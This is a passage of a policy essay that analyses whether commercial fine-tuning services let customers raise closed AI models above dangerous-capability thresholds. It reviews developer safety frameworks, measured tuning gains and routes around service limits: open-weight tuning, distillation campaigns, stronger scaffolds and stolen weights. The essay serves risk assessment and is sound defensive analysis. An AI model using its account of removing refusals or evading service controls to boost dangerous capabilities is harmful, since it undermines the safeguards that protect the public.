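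For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute lists longer reasoning, tools, supporting software, prompts that the testers improved after studying failures, and, in the weapons tests, helpful-only versions. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lists tools, supporting software, varied prompts and many attempts per task, from 10 to 50 in the security tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported tools, repeated attempts and "custom post-training", with helpful-only versions as the example. That phrase could cover training on a dangerous subject, but GPT-5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) didn't specify which tests used which technique. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

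Developers may do more than they publish, but anyone outside these companies who wants to check *C* ≤ *D* for one of these models has only a score from prompting and tools, sometimes with the refusals removed. The inequality between the two sets of methods means that a developer could have matched any customer by training on the same data, but it doesn't apply to a developer that did no training.

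This omission matters little for a model that nobody outside the developer can train. It matters more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google let customers tune and for which the institute lists neither specialist training nor a helpful-only version.

o4-mini is probably the tunable closed model with the best evidence. OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that neither model reached High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In the gpt-oss study, o4-mini's biology scores without refusals were similar to those of gpt-oss. Since gpt-oss stayed below High even after specialist training, o4-mini probably would have too with similar data. This inference relies on an analogy between the two models, and it applies only to customers whose data are no better than OpenAI's.

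OpenAI no longer makes the inability argument about hacking for its newest models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical, the next level up. OpenAI judged that "with the right tools and access" Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

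One strong result with ordinary tools is enough for a developer to stop calling a model safe on the grounds that it lacks the ability to do harm. Specialist training is therefore most useful for models that developers still call safe for that reason, including the older and smaller models that services have tended to offer for tuning.

### OpenAI's frameworks

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. The first dates from September 2023, and twelve developers have one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

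OpenAI wrote in its first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, that fine-tuning for a particular domain "may better elicit model capabilities". In version 2, dated 15 April 2025, the company says its tests should approximate the most that an expected attacker could get out of the model, using a variant that rarely refuses and the best supporting software available. Testers should adjust this to the access that attackers will have, for instance by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". A developer following that example would not clearly have to fine-tune a closed model.

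But OpenAI also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, if the change makes earlier reports on the model "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI decides whether they still apply, and its Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. A footnote adds that models OpenAI itself fine-tunes from a model below High capability will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has risen significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the framework's new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism applies more to the footnote than to the clause on enabling fine-tuning. Neither provision commits OpenAI to a specialist training run before it opens a fine-tuning service.

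In the same document, OpenAI describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because tools and techniques keep improving. A developer that holds this view would need to add a margin to its own score before treating it as the most a customer could reach. OpenAI repeated the point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California and EU law. There it promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. As an example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

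OpenAI can rely on service limits in two ways. It can use limited access to justify lighter elicitation, as above, and for a model over the threshold it can cite restrictions on who gets access, along with refusals and monitoring, as protections against malicious users. The second use seems sounder, because OpenAI then has to show in a separate report that the protections work.

In the governance framework it published on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. By August it was preparing a replacement, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, says the company judges at each stage whether its combined protections are enough for a model's "capabilities and access", so access still counts as part of a case made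 up of several protections.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed a model's release if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds, or if Anthropic had put stronger safeguards in place and tested again. The first condition required the model to fall short of dangerous abilities by some margin, and restrictions on customers did not count toward meeting it.

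*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how early versions of the policy tied levels of capability to required protections and how Anthropic substantially changed it on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review. A claim about how capable customers could make a model would presumably now go into a risk report, where outside reviewers could ask for the training run that supports it.

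In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and to set the warning threshold low enough to leave a buffer before a model reached a dangerous level. Retesting can catch gains that a single test before release would miss, since better training methods can get more out of the same weights. The company considered "deployment context" later, when it planned its response to a model that had reached the warning threshold.

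Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), from September 2025, added comprehensive analyses of a model's capabilities and explicit decisions on whether the risk is acceptable. The current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published on 17 April 2026, adds another set of capability levels for the company to track.

### The EU code

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (10 July 2025) has the strictest wording on elicitation. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code or by other means. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Under the Act, the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*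 (2025).

Signatories promise elicitation that is at least state of the art, and the code gives fine-tuning as one example. They also promise to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario. If a company sells fine-tuning of a model, a realistic attacker may be a skilled group with an account and good data, which the company could hardly match by prompting alone. If it doesn't sell fine-tuning and its weights are secure, the obligation to do a training run is weaker because it rests only on the code's example.

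A developer can also count its restrictions as safeguards under the code. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says the code's example safeguards include giving access gradually, starting with registered users who reach the model over the internet. But the more a developer relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it has to test it, "including under adversarial pressure", and the code's examples of such pressure include fine-tuning attacks. A developer that cites its service's limits would therefore have to have capable people use the service to test how far they can get.

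The code also gives evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. That is enough time for a serious training run if the data already exist. Collecting expert data on a dangerous subject could take much longer, and a specialist customer may have already spent years doing so.

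## Measured gains through the services

Researchers and companies have also published scores for closed models that they tuned through the services. They tested the tuned models on ordinary work: recalling news, fixing bugs, writing database queries and naming the gene behind a disease. None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, but the scores do indicate how much a customer can add, and sometimes whether the gain came from the method or the data.

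### Teaching a model new facts

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), three Stanford researchers, tested how well commercial fine-tuning services teach a model facts it doesn't know. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash through Google's. Their benchmark, *FineTuneBench*, has 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions on four subjects.

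Two of the subjects were new to the models. For the news questions, the researchers took Associated Press articles from September 2024, later than anything in the models' training data, and had GPT-4o write questions with short answers. For the questions about people, a program made up 25 people, each with a name, weight, height, age, job, favourite colour and home town. The other two subjects replaced something the models already knew. One covered changes to medical guidelines, and the other renamed functions in scikit-learn, a popular programming library.

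After training, each model answered the questions it had trained on and then altered versions of them. A model that has learned a fact should still get it right when the wording changes. Training ran for up to 30 epochs on new facts and up to 20 on replacements. The table gives the best result, as the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
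|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, same question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| News, date moved to the future | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| People, same question | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| People, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Code, same question | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, reworded as a coding task | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medicine, same question | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
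| Medicine, reworded as a patient's case | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |

OpenAI's models memorised most of the answers but often couldn't use them. One learned that the temperature at Dodger Stadium for the first pitch on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. Asked about the same date in 2030, it gave the same answer, when it should have declined to predict. The models also did badly when they had to reason from a fact. After learning an invented person's weight, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 45% of yes-or-no questions such as whether the person weighs over 150 pounds. That was 7 percentage points better than before training, but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

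Wu and colleagues report average scores on altered questions of 37% for new facts and 19% for replaced ones, but these averages combine two very different services. Averaged separately, OpenAI's three models score about 60% and 25%, and the two Gemini models score under 1% and about 10%. Even after 30 epochs, Gemini mostly kept replying that it knew of no such person. The researchers suspect that Google's tuning was too weak to overcome the model's earlier training.

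The benchmark gives evidence about the method penalty but not the data advantage, since anyone could have trained on the same facts. A high score limits the penalty. GPT-4o mini got 49 of 50 reworded news questions right, so OpenAI's best method could have added at most one more. On the coding tasks, GPT-4o mini scored 18%, so the penalty could be as large as 82 points. Google's engineers could presumably have made their own model memorise 50 short answers, so the Gemini shortfall was probably almost entirely due to the method penalty.

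Adapter size is unlikely to explain the low scores at OpenAI. The training sets held 50 to 150 short answers, and by the rough estimate given earlier, even a small adapter on a large model has room for millions of tokens. A likelier cause is that each fact appeared in only one form. The researchers tried three other formats on the news questions, such as a sentence with the answer blanked out, and none did better. They didn't try giving each fact in many wordings at once, which a customer could do without any change to the service. Scores on altered questions were also still rising at 30 epochs, long after the models had memorised the originals, so longer training might have helped.

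Wu and colleagues had no unrestricted run of the same models for comparison. They kept nearly all settings at their defaults, though a few small trials with other batch sizes and learning rates brought no improvement. Three of the subjects had only 50 questions each, so the gap between 66% and 56% is five questions and could be chance. Google has since replaced both Gemini models, so developers can't assume its current service would fail in a similar way.

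### Tuning the same data with and without the service

Properly measuring how much a service's limits reduce the gains from fine-tuning takes two runs on the same data from the same starting model, one through the service and one without its limits. Only the developer of a closed model can do both. Outside researchers use an open-weight model for the second run, so a difference in scores may come from the models as much as from the methods.

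*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) compares an open-weight model that the researchers tuned themselves with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which they tuned through OpenAI's service. They matched the settings as closely as they could, but they found no official explanation of OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier and had to assume that OpenAI trains an adapter. Two runs with the same chosen settings can therefore differ in ways the customer doesn't see.

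The run without a service can also be the weaker one. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a study of grading short answers, compared GPT-4o mini, tuned through OpenAI, with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on a university's own hardware. Llama, with 8 billion weights, was the largest model the researchers could tune on one of their graphics processors. Testing alone took 40 to 50 hours per model, which left no computing time for a wide search over settings. The researchers therefore couldn't make full use of the freedoms that OpenAI's customers lack. A developer tuning its own model faces far fewer limits, so academic comparisons of this kind will tend to understate what customers lose by using a service.

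*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that a data set which changed the writing of locally tuned open models did not have the same effect on GPT-4.1 nano tuned through OpenAI's service, possibly because OpenAI mixes in its own training. If so, that training pulls the model back towards its usual behaviour, and customers have no setting to turn it off.

An outsider could get closer to a matched test by tuning an open-weight model, such as one of Mistral's, both directly and through a provider's commercial service. Both runs would start from the same weights, so any difference would come from the service. The result would apply only to that service and that model.

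### Genie, a customer with unusual data

The best-known large gain came from Cosine, the start-up that tuned GPT-4o to build its coding system Genie. The test was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from real open-source software projects. The model reads a problem's description and the project's code, then writes a change to the code, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

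Genie solved 43.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, according to OpenAI. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) had reported 33.2% for untuned GPT-4o, a difference of 10.6 points, or 53 problems. On the full SWE-bench, Genie reached 30.08%, compared with the previous best of 19.27%.

Most of the effort went into the data. Software projects keep a record of finished changes, but not of how the engineer found the right file or what they first had to learn about the project. Cosine's *Technical Report* describes a data set that reconstructs those steps for each task, so that the model learns to look for information before it writes code. The data set contained billions of tokens, only 21% of them in Python, the benchmark's language. The rest covered 14 other languages and formats, with tasks ranging from new features to documentation.

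At first Genie handled its own mistakes badly, because engineers usually publish code that works and the model had never been trained on code that failed. To fix this, Cosine repeatedly had the trained model attempt tasks from the training set, for which the company already had the finished code. When an attempt failed, Cosine made a new example showing how to correct it and trained the next version on that example. With each round, the model's first attempts improved and needed smaller corrections. Cosine also broke working code on purpose to produce errors that models commonly make.

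This procedure used only supervised fine-tuning, but it gave Cosine some of the benefit of reinforcement learning because the model's own attempts shaped the next round of training. This fits Li and Liu's view of what good data can do.

Cosine also had better access than ordinary customers. The first models it could tune had context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, too small to hold the relevant parts of a large project. Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, explains in the Latent Space podcast interview *Is finetuning GPT4o worth it?* that the company then joined an experimental programme and tuned GPT-4 Turbo, which could read 128,000 tokens. It later moved to GPT-4o. The larger window mattered because Genie could solve about half of the problems that filled 60,000 tokens, which were too long for the earlier models.

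Pullen also says OpenAI matched the adapter's size to the amount of data, because a large adapter learns almost nothing from 20 examples. OpenAI allowed Cosine a larger adapter than the public service offered, and Cosine had to change how the learning rate varied during training. Pullen still couldn't tell whether the adapter or the model would be the limit if more data stopped helping. If the customer with the best access couldn't tell these apart, a customer with a standard account has little chance of measuring their own method penalty.

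Money was a smaller obstacle than access. OpenAI's public price for training GPT-4o was $25 per million tokens, or $25,000 per billion. Training on several billion tokens would cost far less than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI's researchers assumed for an attacker in their gpt-oss study. Generating the examples was probably the bigger expense, since Pullen says Cosine's data set was as large as the company could afford to generate.

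### How far Genie's score can be trusted

Cosine reported the score itself. Genie was kept off the official leaderboard because the benchmark's organisers had begun to ask for a record of how each model worked, and Cosine refused to provide one that a competitor could have trained on. Cosine did publish the final patches for the full benchmark, so anyone could run the tests on them. The podcast Latent Space treats OpenAI's announcement as corroboration, but OpenAI was promoting its new fine-tuning service, and one of the podcast's hosts says he is a small investor in Cosine.

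A more serious concern is that Genie may have learned some of SWE-bench's answers in training. The benchmark takes its problems from public projects, and Cosine trained Genie on real software changes. Cosine's report doesn't say whether it kept the benchmark's projects out of the training data. The published patches don't settle the question, because patches learned this way would also pass the tests.

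Genie and OpenAI's GPT-4o also used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and decides what it sees at each step. Scaffolds matter a lot on this kind of task. When Cosine let Genie jump from a function's name to its definition, the share of relevant code it found rose from 54% to over 60%. Some of the 10.6-point difference could come from such tools, but the published results don't include an untuned version of Genie, which would show how much.

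OpenAI's 33.2% also came from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned for the test, so it doesn't show what OpenAI could have scored with its own training methods and a team working on the data. Genie's result therefore suggests that a customer can beat a developer who relied on prompting and tools, but it doesn't prove that a customer can beat a developer's unrestricted run. The result still matters because developers mostly report what their closed models can do with prompting and tools, sometimes with refusals removed.

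The benchmark has since lost standing. OpenAI called it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), meaning that the problems had got into models' training data. OpenAI also audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later had to audit that too. Faulty tests lower every model's score, so they distort the comparison between two versions of GPT-4o less than they distort either score alone. But a model that has seen the original fix is more likely to pass a test that accepts only that fix, so the missing information about Cosine's training data matters more.

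Genie had lost its lead by July 2025, when SWE-bench reported that an agent program of 100 lines had solved 65% of the Verified problems, 21 points more than Genie. Customers' gains may therefore be temporary, because newer models soon pass them. Pullen expected to keep pace, saying that Cosine could use the same training file on any newly tunable model and that better models would help him generate better data. If he is right, customers can carry a data advantage from one model to the next.

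Genie is mainly evidence about the data advantage, because Cosine used its own examples and OpenAI had removed part of the method penalty by giving Cosine a longer window and a larger adapter. However, the 10.6-point gap combines the effects of the data, the tuning and the scaffold, and outsiders can't separate them. A customer of the public service in August 2024 would probably have gained less with the same data.

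### Distyl's database queries

Distyl, another early tester of GPT-4o fine-tuning, took first place in 2024 on BIRD, a benchmark for turning English questions into database queries. Its system scored 71.83%. According to OpenAI, the next entry, which used an open-weight model, scored 70.37%, and human experts scored 92.96%. The BIRD team ran the final test itself on questions it keeps private, so this result is easier to trust than Genie's.

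Distyl's researchers describe the system in *The Death of Schema Linking?* (Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024). They used just 500 of BIRD's 9,428 training examples, which they chose in rounds. After each round, they tested the model on BIRD's public development questions, had it explain its failures, and used the explanations to pick the next examples. They stopped when the model reached a target score.

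They also built a pipeline around the model that added fuller descriptions of the database to each question, had the model write several queries and chose the most consistent one, and sent failed queries back for correction. The table compares three models with and without the pipeline on a tenth of the development questions.

| Model | Alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tuned | 59.18% | 67.35% |
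| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untuned | 57.82% | 60.54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, untuned | 53.74% | 59.18% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 147 questions. If that was the sample size, tuned GPT-4o answered two more questions correctly than untuned Gemini when each worked alone, and ten more with the pipeline. Tuning may have helped GPT-4o use the extra material, or GPT-4o may already have been better at using it. The comparison omits untuned GPT-4o, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of tuning. Maamari and colleagues also used the development questions to guide training, so the tuned model's scores on them are probably slightly inflated.

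*Dubo-SQL* (2024), a paper on a rival system, gives a rough baseline: it lists plain GPT-4 at 54.89% on the held-back test questions in December 2023. Distyl's 71.83% is about 17 points higher, but the difference also includes the effects of a newer model and the whole pipeline. The second version of Dubo-SQL dropped fine-tuning and instead put well-chosen examples into GPT-4's prompt. It scored 1.63 points higher on the development questions than the tuned model.

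Distyl's training examples were public, so OpenAI and every competitor could have used them, and any data advantage came from choosing 500 good ones. The case is therefore better evidence about the service's training method than about private data. A supervised job on a few hundred examples was enough for a winning system, which suggests that the method didn't severely limit performance on this task. How much it did limit performance is unknown, because OpenAI didn't publish its own run on the same examples.

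### Finding the gene behind a rare disease

In a December 2024 livestream, OpenAI demonstrated reinforcement fine-tuning by training o1-mini, a small reasoning model, to name the gene responsible for a patient's rare disease. Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab, had compiled the data with colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin and elsewhere. They drew on hundreds of published case reports, recording each patient's symptoms, the symptoms that were absent, and the gene at fault. OpenAI used about 1,100 cases for training.

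The model answered with a list of genes, most likely first. The grader gave full marks if the right gene came first, about 0.7 if it came second, and less if it came lower. No gene in the test cases appeared as an answer in the training cases, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising which symptoms go with which gene.

After tuning, o1-mini put the right gene first in 31% of about 200 test cases. *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025), a blog post, reports that it scored 17% before tuning. The larger o1, which OpenAI had released the day before, scored 25% without tuning. The Decoder reports that the tuned model included the right gene anywhere in its list in up to 45% of cases.

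A rise from 17% to 31% is 28 more correct cases out of 200, too many to attribute to chance. The lead over o1 is about 12 cases and could be due to chance. OpenAI also chose this example for a product launch. Reese said he had no like-for-like comparison with existing genetics software, which normally works from the patient's DNA as well as the symptoms.

If the lead over o1 is real, it weakens the protection a developer gets from letting customers tune only its smaller models. A developer that tested o1 with prompts alone would have recorded a best score of 25% on this task, which a customer with a good data set then beat with a smaller, cheaper model.

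The case is evidence of a data advantage, because Reese's group had the medical knowledge to turn scattered reports into graded examples, while OpenAI contributed the training. The method penalty may have been small, since OpenAI described its reinforcement service as "the same technique that we use internally" to train its leading models. But customers still work within the service's graders and limits, and OpenAI gave no score for o1-mini trained on Reese's cases without those limits.

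The blog post comes closer to an unrestricted run. It describes training the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on about 600 examples, which took 12 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $50. The task was related but easier, because the model ranked the genes in a list it was given. Accuracy rose 26 points, from 24% to 50%, on about 270 test questions, matching a Llama model nine times the size. OpenAI's customers gained 14 points, but with a different model on a different task, so the 12-point difference can't be attributed to the training method.

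The same study also compared giving partial credit for a right answer lower in the list, much as OpenAI's grader did, with scoring only the first place. The two methods did equally well at putting the right gene first. Partial credit helped only with getting it into the top five or further down, so a smoother grader doesn't always raise the score that matters most to the customer.

*Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* reports that in 36% of cases the untrained model reasoned for so long that it ran out of room before giving an answer. Telling it to use 200 words or fewer raised its accuracy from 24% to 38% without any training. Adding one line to the prompt could therefore achieve more than half of the apparent gain from training. OpenAI's "before" figure for o1-mini might be too low for a similar reason, and so might any score that a developer records as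 *D* after testing with a single prompt.

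## Ways to get the gain without the service

The limits of a fine-tuning service apply only to people who use it. Someone who wants a model with a particular skill can instead tune an open-weight model, train a model on a stronger model's answers, build better software around a closed model, or steal its weights. Tuning an open-weight model doesn't change *C*, the best score customers can reach with the closed model, but it does affect how much protection a low *C* gives. Better software and theft can raise the closed model's own score above the developer's.

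### Tuning an open-weight model

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B better at fixing software bugs. The training data came from public records of finished code changes on GitHub, excluding every project that appears in SWE-bench. For each bug report, the model wrote a change to the code. The change scored between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text matched the one the engineers had made, or −1 if the answer was badly formatted.

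The tuned model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, where Cosine's Genie scored 43.8%. It wrote 500 candidate fixes for each problem, and software picked one by running tests the model had also written. Wei and colleagues report no score for untuned Llama in that set-up. They compare the tuned and untuned models on a simpler version, in which the model receives the files that need changing and makes one attempt.

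In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) reached a higher score with a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using only supervised fine-tuning. They trained it on 100,000 records of another open-weight model, GLM-4.7, working through tasks at a computer terminal.

| Model and researchers | Test | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Wei and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified, files supplied, one attempt | 5.4% | 34.8% |
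| Llama 3.3 70B (Wei and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified, 500 candidate fixes | Not reported | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Raoof and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Raoof and colleagues) | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks at a command line | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-32B (Raoof and colleagues) | Average of seven benchmarks | 22.8% | 44.8% |

Much of Llama's gain probably came from learning to format its answers correctly. The untuned model wrote a correctly formatted change for only 12.2% of the problems, and the tuned one for 95.6%. Among correctly formatted answers, the untuned model was right about 44% of the time (5.4 / 12.2) and the tuned one about 36% (34.8 / 95.6). The untuned model may have managed the format mostly on easier problems, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training mainly uncovered an ability the model already had. Taking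 a majority vote over 20 attempts tripled the untuned model's score from 5.4% to 16.6% without any training.

The Llama run would also have nearly fit within a commercial service's limits. It drew 32 problems at each of 1,600 steps, so it used at most 51,200 problems. OpenAI caps a reinforcement job at 50,000 examples, and its Python grader could compute a text-similarity score like the one Wei and colleagues used. The freedom of open weights may therefore explain little of the gain.

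Raoof and colleagues put most of their effort into the data. They tuned a small model on 10,000 examples from each of 95 sources of tasks, and its score on 100 SWE-bench problems ranged from 0% to 32% depending on the source. Each trial took 160 GPU hours, so this comparison alone took about 15,200. One of the four sources they kept had only 997 problems. Recording more attempts at the same problems stopped helping beyond about 30,000 examples, but scores kept rising after a program reworded those 997 problems into more than 21,000 versions.

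Gains this large may not carry over to dangerous skills or to stronger models. Untuned Qwen3-32B had a lot of room to improve, whereas OpenAI's worst-case study found that security training added little to gpt-oss, which already had extensive practice with tools. Even Qwen3-32B improved unevenly, by 41 points on a benchmark of medical tasks but only 3.5 points on one of code editing. Both projects used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since stopped recommending. But Raoof and colleagues published their data and model, so anyone can now get this gain without repeating the search.

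### Renting the training

Open weights used to be of limited use to people without many graphics processors. Thinking Machines, the company whose researchers studied adapters, now offers Tinker, a service that handles the scheduling and hardware for tuning open-weight models as large as Qwen-235B-A22B, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). VentureBeat reports that customers control the loss function, the training loop and the data from their own code. Ordinary services for closed models don't offer custom loss functions, so a Tinker customer has more choice of method than an OpenAI customer, though with a different set of models.

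Thinking Machines has since released Inkling, its own model for people to customise. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and that customers can tune it on Tinker. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and redistribute it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's statement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today".

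Tinker trains models on the company's own machines, so the company could screen data and turn customers away, as OpenAI does. That would protect much less than screening does for a closed model, because a rejected customer can download the same weights and train them on other hardware. The customer still needs good data and the knowledge to use them, which for a dangerous subject are probably harder to get than processors.

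### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points. Four months may be an underestimate. At the recent rate of 14 to 15 points a year, the best models take more than six months to gain 8 points, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 more than eight months apart.

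The lag is longer in computer security, one of the subjects that matter most here. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026. The strongest open model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the lag holds, a cap on what customers can add to a new closed model gives roughly half a year's delay before somebody can download a model of similar strength and train it without a cap.

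Open-weight models have already caught up with older closed models. In Epoch's May table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, compared with 146.9 for o4-mini and 137.6 for GPT-4.1, the two strongest models on OpenAI's public fine-tuning list. Someone OpenAI turned away could therefore have started from a stronger model than OpenAI's customers had. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which became tunable through Google's service in June, scored 156.3. That is nearly 5 points above Kimi K2.6, although Epoch's margins of error for the two overlap.

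### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's documentation lists it as a use of its fine-tuning service, because a small model can learn to nearly match a more expensive one on a specific task. Raoof and colleagues distilled from GLM-4.7, and Axios reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

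Developers object when competitors distill their closed models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, ran "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said they broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies. It also called distillation a legitimate and widely used method that leading developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune's (2026) report of the accusation touched on where standard industry practice begins.

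A developer's tests of its closed model don't cover a model that someone else has distilled from it. Whoever trained the new model holds its weights and can keep tuning it without a provider. But the new model will usually be weaker than the original, and its maker has to collect the training answers through the provider's ordinary interface, where refusals and monitoring still apply. Distillation is therefore better suited to copying general skill, such as programming, than to copying knowledge that the closed model declines to give.

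The strongest model isn't necessarily the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model separately on the work of five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed OpenAI model, was the best of the five on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student, which solved 21.7% of 100 SWE-bench problems, compared with 28.0% for GLM-4.7's student and 33.3% for Kimi K2.5's. Elsewhere in the study, longer records of work made better training data, so a model that finishes in few steps may give a student less to learn from. Wei and colleagues used no closed model's answers, and their tuned Llama still outscored three earlier open projects that had trained on answers from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if developers stopped all unauthorised distillation, people would still have good open teachers, at least for programming.

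### Better software around an untouched model

Users can raise a closed model's score without changing its weights. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. This is often a better way to add new facts than fine-tuning, since the tuned models in FineTuneBench made poor use of the facts they had memorised. Users can also give the model better tools or a better scaffold.

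Wei and colleagues list published SWE-bench Verified scores for untuned GPT-4o with two scaffolds. It solved 23.2% of the problems with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each step, and 38.8% with Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of stages. The difference of 15.6 points, or 78 problems, is larger than Genie's 10.6-point lead over OpenAI's own figure for untuned GPT-4o. Genie's lead over the Agentless score is 5 points.

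Extra attempts also help, but with diminishing returns. The tuned Llama model solved 33.6% of the problems when it wrote 20 candidate fixes for each, 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500. These gains require more computing time but no further training.

A developer can build any scaffold its users can, but users are far more numerous and have longer to look for a good one. If a developer records *D* with a mediocre scaffold, users with a better one may exceed *D* without applying for fine-tuning, and no limit on the service will prevent that. When it introduced SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o, 5.6 points below the Agentless result. The provider can still monitor these users.

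### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights escapes all of the fine-tuning service's limits. They can modify the model as freely as an open-weight one, and it may be the developer's newest model.

In the invented example from earlier, the developer scored 40, a customer with better data reached 45 through the service, and the developer's method would have reached 50 with the customer's data. If the danger threshold *T* is 48, the service is safe even though the customer beat the developer. Someone who stole the weights, and had the same data and methods as good as the developer's, would reach 50 and cross the threshold. The service's restrictions lower the achievable score by 5 points, but only while the weights stay secret.

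Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it without the service's limits, so a developer that cites those limits as evidence of safety is also relying on its security. Barnett and Thiergart thought that security too weak to keep out a determined state. A thief would still need the hardware to run and train a large model, and people who know how, which rules out most criminals but not states. States are also the attackers most likely to own data that the developer has never seen. After a theft, the attackers with the largest data advantage would therefore no longer be held back by the service's training methods.

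Theft matters less when the developer's own score (*D*) is far below the threshold (*T*). If *D* were 20 and *T* were 60, a thief would need to gain 40 points.

### Risk compared with what is already available

Even if a developer proves that no customer can raise its model above *D*, the world isn't necessarily safer, because that depends on what people can do without the service. Let *A* be the best score anyone could reach on the same dangerous task by another route, such as tuning an open-weight model. The table compares *A* and *C* with the danger threshold.

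| | Nobody can reach the threshold elsewhere (*A* < *T*) | Somebody can reach it elsewhere (*A* ≥ *T*) |
|---|---|---|
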